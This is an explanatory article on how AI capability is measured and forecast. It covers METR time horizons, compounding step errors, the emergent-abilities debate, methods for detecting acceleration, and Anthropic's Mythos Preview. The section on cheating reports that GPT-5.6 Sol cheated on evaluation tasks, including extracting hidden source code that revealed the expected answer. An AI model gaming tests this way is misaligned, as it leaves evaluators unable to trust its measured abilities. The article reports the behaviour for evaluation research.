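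A logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 8.4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Better prediction is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, but the shared slope comes mostly from weaker systems, and nobody can use this suite to check whether the strongest systems follow it beyond 30 hours.

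### Noisy task lengths and a handful of tasks

Human times are a noisy measure of a task's true length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be shorter than recorded, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest.

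To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added increasing amounts of artificial noise, refitted the curves each time, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the estimate by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR can't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent estimates by only 10–15%.

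Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises time horizons by 28–47%.

The trend is much more robust than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all task lengths were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would matter more. Such an error could exist if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test. With a doubling time of about four months, a factor-of-two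 error in one system's horizon is equivalent to four months of progress.

A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR checked whether systems did better on tasks they might have seen in training. Most estimates changed by 5–10% when METR used the private tasks alone, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. These tasks reward optimizing a program, which Opus 4.6 does well in general. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy an estimate is when it depends on so few tasks.

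All of these alternative values lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 61 hours. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of statistical uncertainty, ahead of any decision about the curve.

### Equally long tasks are not equally hard

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, falls in this range. The 50% chance of success at that length therefore reflects differences between tasks much more than an even chance on each one.

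A Bayesian reanalysis from early 2026 allowed for these differences by giving each task its own discrimination and difficulty. It modeled difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of human completion time, plus a random amount for each task. One standard deviation of that random amount was equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 4.7, so a ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as a typical 47-minute task.

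The reanalysis then distinguished two meanings of an 80% time horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the same measure for a random task of that length. The two are equal at 50%, because unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out. At 80%, the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes.

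METR had reported about 15 minutes for that system. According to the reanalysis, METR was roughly calculating the typical horizon, so its 80% figures were about ten times too high for anyone who wants to delegate a random task.

A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length, so differences in difficulty among those tasks have already flattened the curve, just as they flatten a test's expected score curve. The researcher who did the reanalysis accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon but doubted that it was the marginal one either.

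That left the size of the marginal horizon in dispute. For the latest system in the exchange, the reanalysis gave 5 minutes and METR gave 42. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The statistician suggested that the reanalysis had counted errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If so, 5 minutes is too low, but we can't determine the right figure from this suite because so few of the longest tasks have measured human completion times.

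A 99% horizon is even harder to measure. METR estimates in its January note that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every system's success rate to 98%, every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

The reanalysis also fitted four curves for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, two that accelerate, and one that levels off. On METR's scale, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizons. All four curves fitted the data about equally well, with the same average squared error (0.067) in the predicted chances of success, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the others all reached it eventually.

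METR's researcher objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. Refitting the curves with the older systems included did not show which fit best, but it revealed a bend in the trend that no single smooth curve followed well. METR's original paper had found that exponential growth in the time horizon fit the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. That result rules out some shapes, but not the milder acceleration or slowdown in the reanalysis.

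Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. They fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve changes the estimates mainly for systems of GPT-4's generation, and nearly coincides with the straight-line fit for the strongest systems. They warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the suite.

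### Cheating, and a new set of tasks

With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on how METR scores a handful of questionable successes. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
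|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which probably underestimates a system that could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the upper limit rises to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the system was not far beyond the best existing ones, because the time-horizon suite could no longer show this.

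Other suites have the same problem. *Think Fast* measures the length of tasks that AI systems can do without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the system's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and time horizons are still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. METR had to estimate how long people would need for the new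 tasks, so errors in those estimates are likely to remain a concern.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which AI systems did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used Anthropic's internal evidence to estimate the company's rate of progress.

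## Can steady progress look like a sudden jump, and a real jump look like nothing?

Suppose an AI developer's systems improve by one logit per period, and every item on a benchmark has difficulty 0. The table shows the systems' expected scores on items with discrimination 1, on items with discrimination 3, and on long tasks that require getting 50 steps with discrimination 1 right in a row.

| Ability (logits) | One step, a = 1 | One step, a = 3 | 50 steps, a = 1 |
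|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.01% | <0.1% |
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% | <0.1% |
| −1 | 27% | 5% | <0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | <0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | <0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | >99.9% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | >99.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 99.3% | >99.9% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.8% | >99.9% | 88% |
| 7 | 99.9% | >99.9% | 96% |

In the first column of scores, the gains grow from 7 points per period to 23, then shrink to 3 and 1, which looks like acceleration followed by stagnation. With a discrimination of 3, the same progress raises the score from 5% to 50% to 95% in two periods.

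Converting the scores to logits removes both illusions. Scores of 5%, 50% and 95% are equally spaced on the logit scale, so steady progress looks steady. However, wrongly assuming a discrimination of 1 would make each step look three times its real size. The conversion also works less well if items vary in difficulty, because the score curve then flattens in places.

A real jump can also be nearly invisible. If a system that scores 95% gains one logit, its score rises only to about 98%. On 100 items, that rise is only 1.2 times its standard error. Even a gain of three logits, about the distance from 50% to 95%, would raise the score only from 95% to 99.7%. If faulty items cap scores at 96%, no gain in ability can raise a score of 95% by more than one point. Jumps can also be hidden near zero. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and its far more capable successor GPT-2 would both score 0%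 on FrontierMath.

### Many steps in a row

Suppose a task takes N steps and a system passes each step with probability p. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the system finishes the task with probability pᴺ. On a 50-step task, a system that is 99% reliable per step finishes 61% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes 95% of the time. A 100-item test of single steps would barely separate these two systems, because they would fail 1 and 0.1 items on average. Systems A and B, at 95% and 99% per step, would finish 8% and 61% of the 50-step tasks.

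An evaluator needs roughly 1,000 single-step items per system to have an 80% chance of telling 99% per-step accuracy from 99.9%, but only about 20 of the 50-step tasks. Those 20 tasks also contain 1,000 steps, so the long tasks are no more informative per step. They combine the steps into far fewer results, and the two systems' success rates on them are far enough apart to distinguish easily.

Long tasks also become possible later. When a system's ability θ is well above the difficulty of the steps (here 0), its chance of finishing is approximately

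pᴺ ≈ exp(−N·e^(−θ)) = exp(−e^(−(θ − ln N))).

This is the lopsided curve that approaches 100% slowly. Doubling the number of steps moves it 0.69 logits to the right without changing its shape. In the table, the success rate on 50-step tasks is only 9% when the single-step score is 95%, so most of the improvement on long tasks comes after the single-step test has saturated.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task a system can finish with probability s. The length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the reliability per step. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. For this length to start at one step and double every period, reliability per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%. The gains in reliability keep shrinking while the length grows exponentially.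 Measured in logits, reliability rises by about 0.69 with each doubling near the top.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time. A model that was equally reliable on every turn would need a per-turn accuracy of about 95.5% or lower to do that badly, so the near-perfect models must have become less reliable as they went on.

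The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of the decline. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more errors, the models made more errors at turn 100. Some decline remained even with an error-free record. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

In another test, where the models did all the steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If each model's reliability was constant from step to step, Claude failed about five times as often per step, the same ratio as between A and B. But if these lengths correspond to a 50% chance of success, both models were more than 99.8% reliable per step and would usually get a perfect score on a test of 100 single steps.

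### How far independence can be trusted

If we don't assume that errors on different steps are independent, a system that is 99% reliable on each of 50 steps could complete the whole task anywhere from 50% to 99% of the time. The rate is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of attempts, and 50% if no two errors occur in the same attempt. For a system that is 99.9% reliable on each step, the range is 95% to 99.9%. The two ranges overlap, so the system that is more reliable on each step isn't necessarily better at the whole task.

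The ability to recover from errors matters just as much. If a system that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its success rate rises from 61% to 95%. A test that marks single answers does not measure this ability, so two systems with identical scores on it can perform very differently on long tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding idea to METR's time-horizon data. Ord's model gives an AI agent a constant risk of failure, or hazard, for each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

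S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it.

This one-parameter curve fitted the early data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual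 rate was above 20%.

The constant-hazard model fits some later systems less well. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which s sets the timescale and the hazard falls during a task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI system, about 0.6 for most of them, and 0.37 for people. Because of the results for AI systems, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, changing k from 1 to 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

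A falling curve doesn't prove a falling hazard, though. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have one of 10 hours. Average success is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks, while a single constant hazard would predict 22% on the two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant on every task, but nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are those with the 10-hour half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

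*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises during a task, and shows how repeated runs can help. If the hazard is constant, the chance of passing a task twice in two runs equals the chance of passing a task of twice the length once. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, the longer task would have to be more than twice as long for the two chances to be equal.

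In METR's older data, the matching length was less than double for all five frontier models, which points to a rising hazard. In the current suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao warns that the same pattern could arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, so agents always pass some tasks of a given length and always fail others. Settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with their adding task and found that models that did not reason first made errors more often as the task went on.

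METR's data don't establish that AI systems fail long tasks because the risk of error compounds with each step. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each task as a single opponent with a chess-style rating that rises with the task's length, and this explains the data about as well as compounding does. So pᴺ is a good reason to expect large differences on long tasks, but a poor way to calculate them from a single-step score.

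### The dispute over emergent abilities

Compounding is also at the center of a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On an arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models scored near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On Word in Context, where models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

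Wei and colleagues considered whether giving credit only for exact answers could hide gradual improvement. They thought this was at best part of the explanation for sudden jumps, because these also appeared on classification tasks, which don't involve a chain of steps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric caused most of these jumps. In their model, the chance of getting one token (a short piece of text) right rises smoothly with the number of parameters, N. The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is

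accuracy = exp(−L(N/c)^α),

where c is a constant and α is negative. If accuracy per token goes from 50% to 80% to 95%, accuracy on five-token answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls much less dramatically, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

When model size is on a logarithmic axis, as it usually is, longer answers shift this curve toward larger models without making it steeper. Its flat beginning then falls within the range of sizes that developers have trained.

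The researchers tested their explanation on four GPT-3-family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped, but improvement was smooth when the researchers counted the token edits needed to correct the same answers. They also added more test questions, which showed that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. A model with 0.1% accuracy will score zero on 100 questions about 90% of the time.

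More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. These metrics are also common, which weakens the figure as evidence that they cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more directly by rescoring LaMDA on tasks where it had shown jumps, using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. They concluded that the reported emergent abilities might be artifacts, not that language models can't have such abilities.

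### When all-or-nothing success is what matters

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often the right measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer such as 37 is of little use. Some jumps also remained under smoother measures. When a model transcribed words into the phonetic alphabet, its loss, a continuous measure of prediction error, still had a sharp bend. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict when exact-match scores would rise sharply.

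Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle to show how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks follow the same pattern because every step has to succeed. If the steps are known, their reliability can be used to make a rough forecast. But people often don't know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it, so steady improvement can still lead to a surprise.

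Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a change in performance that the choice of metric could not explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of by size. On four of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks they examined further, the turning point remained when they measured the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. Performance climbed gradually after that point, so this is better evidence of a threshold than of a sudden jump.

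### Chance in training, and jumps that averages hide

Research since 2025 supports parts of both positions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task with numbers longer than any in training, models of the same size tended to form two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. Once models were large enough to learn the method at all, the share that learned it rose fairly smoothly with size.

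A developer who trains only one model of each size can therefore see a jump that would have appeared at a different size with another random seed. If the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, the most likely results are failures at the smaller sizes and successes at the larger ones, with a single jump between them. The models on either side of the jump do differ in whether they learned the skill, but the size at which the jump appears depends partly on chance.

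The two groups remained visible under continuous measures. Zhao and colleagues also retrained 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that included some MMLU questions, after resetting the final layers of each copy to different random values. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large learned the format. The jump was therefore mostly in the ability to take the test, so it is weak evidence about whether models also gain knowledge suddenly.

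Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism behind sudden jumps in Pythia, a family of small language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They gave the models short prompts, such as a sequence to repeat, and tracked the probability of the correct next token. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighboring snapshots. The jump came earlier on average in larger models, and at each of the two largest sizes, all ten training runs with different random seeds learned the repetition task.

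The sudden rise coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the snapshot from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, because they measured probability, which is continuous, and tested the cause directly. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple.

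Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts because even similar prompts began to work at slightly different times. A benchmark averages over many such prompts, so if a model learns 1,000 skills abruptly but at different points in training, a test with one question on each will show a smooth rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which combining easy and hard questions creates an apparent threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump persists across different metrics, subsets of questions and prompts, and whether researchers can identify a mechanism for it. Researchers can check a suspiciously smooth curve by plotting each question separately, on a continuous measure and at closely spaced points in training.

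## Has AI ability accelerated, and could these scales tell?

Ability accelerates when it rises by more units per year than before. To detect this, researchers need to place many successive systems fairly precisely on one scale, and they need enough time for the new pace to stand out from the noise. They also have to assume that a unit is the same size at the top of the scale as lower down, which test answers alone can't establish.

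### How soon a doubled pace would show

Suppose an index that has been rising by 15 points per year starts to rise by 30. Developers release 20 leading models a year, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers fit a new line to the models released since the change, the standard error of its slope is about 10 points per year after three months, 4 after six months and 1.5 after a year. The increase of 15 points per year is therefore only 1.5 standard errors after three months, but nearly 4 after six.

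This assumes that the researchers know when the change happened. Ho and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the date is unknown. They simulated models whose capabilities rose at a constant rate and then faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They fitted their capability scale to the simulated scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models (the best at their release), estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded a set multiple of the slope before it.

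When all models began improving twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. The method detected an acceleration 27% faster when it affected all models than when it affected a quarter of them. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

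The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably partly because a line through a few recent models can be steep by chance, and searching for the best date makes it more likely that the method will find such a line.

If the method catches 90% of real doublings, an alarm multiplies the odds that a doubling really occurred by 0.90/0.38, or 2.4. Someone who thought an acceleration was 20% likely before the alarm should think it 37% likely afterward. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations to investigate further.

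### The bend in 2024

On real data, the same method found a bend in April 2024. Frontier models gained 0.352 units of capability per year before then and 0.689 per year afterward, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio is 1.95, just under the cutoff of 2 that Ho and colleagues had chosen, so it did not count as a detection under their rule. But the evidence is practically as strong as if the ratio had reached 2, since that exact value has no special significance. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when their doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

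Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, could still have caused the acceleration, even though the first ones appeared several months after April 2024. If they brought a one-off gain of 4 ECI points in October 2024 and also raised the pace from 8 points per year to 16, the old and new trend lines would cross six months earlier, in April. A fit that allows a change in pace but no one-off gain tends to date the change too early in such a case.

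Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index fitted to individual math questions, and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors in predicting later models' results, then added one more observation and repeated. It judged the shapes mainly by their error over the following six months.

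Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best across them. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This held for four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

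These three confirmations are not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the same math benchmarks as the math index. All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

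WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

### Could the benchmarks have caused the bend?

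A rival explanation for the 2024 bend is that newer benchmarks distinguish more sharply between models and favor reasoning models. Either property could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

A new benchmark that discriminates more sharply between models would make ability appear to accelerate if the fit underestimated the benchmark's slope, because each gain in score would then look like a larger gain in ability than it was. The risk is greatest if the old benchmarks are nearly saturated by the time models start to do well on the new ones, since few models then have informative scores on both.

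The second property is which skills the benchmarks test. Reasoning models may have gained a lot in mathematics, coding and puzzles but much less elsewhere. If newer benchmarks mostly test those skills, the index will count a narrow gain as a general one. METR's tasks are largely programming tasks that a computer can check, so the trend in time horizons could steepen for the same reason. The agreement between time horizons and the ECI is therefore weak evidence against this explanation.

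Epoch AI's frontier data give some evidence against the first mechanism. The best score among non-reasoning models rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, about 9.5 points per year, which is close to the pace before the bend. If wrong slopes had inflated progress everywhere, these models should have appeared to speed up too. The comparison is rough because the interval for one of the models, the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, runs from 124 to 137.

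Wrong slopes might instead have stretched only the upper part of the scale, which non-reasoning models had not reached. Every developer's trend would then steepen at about the same level of ability. But when the blogger nostalgebraist broke the ECI down by developer, in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's did not steepen until late 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out before Anthropic's trend steepened, yet it scored 2.26 units in Ho and colleagues' fit, about the same as OpenAI's o1 at 2.28. Anthropic's models had therefore passed through part of the range in which OpenAI's sped up, without speeding up themselves.

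The idea that newer benchmarks favor reasoning models is harder to dismiss. To test it, researchers could give old and new models the same set of questions, which should range widely in difficulty and include subjects that developers have not trained for. Results on individual questions would let them estimate discrimination directly and check whether the bend appears in every group of questions. They could also run one model with reasoning on and off. If newer benchmarks favor reasoning, turning it on should raise scores more on new benchmarks than on equally difficult old ones.

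### A frontier can bend when no developer speeds up

Following only the best model at each date creates another bias, because the highest of several straight lines can bend upward but never downward. Suppose one developer's models gain 8 points per year, and a rival's start 8 points behind but gain 16 per year. The rival takes the lead after a year, and the slope of the frontier then doubles, although neither developer has changed pace.

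Revenue figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show a related effect. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold per year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

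A change in which developer leads can't fully explain the 2024 bend, because OpenAI's own trend steepened. Such a change is still a good reason to look at each developer separately, as Anthropic did with its own models in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected partners. In the system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic scored the model on its own version of the ECI, often called the AECI. It also fitted a line with one bend to the scores of its successive models and reported how the result depended on where it put the bend.

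| Bend placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is so large because the line after the bend covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over such a short period, a 2-point error in the new model's score changes the slope by 12 points per year and the ratio by about 0.8. Using the date Anthropic first had the model, instead of the announcement date, would also change the slope.

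The higher ratio led to the claim that Anthropic had made eight months of progress in two, since 4.28 times two months is 8.6 months. Other calculations give smaller figures. On Anthropic's graph, the score rose from about 153 to about 161, and a gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points per year. That is five months ahead of the trend, or seven months of progress in two. The jump is large by all these calculations, but one model's jump doesn't establish a new pace of progress.

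Anthropic warned that few unsaturated benchmarks supported the estimate. It attributed the gain to specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It did not publish the details, so outsiders can't check this. Another possible cause is the model's size, since Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new tier of larger models. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old trend. That would fit a one-off gain from a larger model, but Opus 4.7 may also have come too soon to benefit from Mythos Preview's help with research.

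Time horizons could not show whether AI ability had accelerated. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. At one doubling every three months, 8.6 months of progress would raise that to 87 hours, but converting the 8-point gain at 4.5 to 5 points per doubling gives only 36 to 41 hours. METR estimated 17.4 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was below both projections but already longer than METR's tasks could measure reliably.

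Comparisons with Epoch AI's index can also mislead. The two indices use different benchmarks and models, so their values are not interchangeable. Epoch AI uses public scores from many developers. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, which may still leave room for higher scores when public ones are saturated, but Anthropic may also have trained its models to do well on them. Whether a model looks exceptional also depends on which trend it is compared with. When a commentator converted the AECI values to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview looked roughly in line with the trend for all developers, although it was far above Anthropic's own.

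### A jump in one field

Mythos Preview drew the most attention for its ability to attack computer systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

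Some observers had thought the two models were about equal, for two reasons. Several evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and the first comparisons relied on benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym, on which the April version was close to the maximum score. The gap became clear on newer benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

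Epoch AI also had to account for impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Any cap of 50% or more gave similar results. On CyberGym, Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score but suspected that this correction was too small.

The index mostly measures the ability to exploit flaws, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering them. It instead examined the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to a program for finding such flaws, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI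 concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Six more months of models made it possible to ask whether Mythos Preview was an isolated jump. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress from inside the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

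Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
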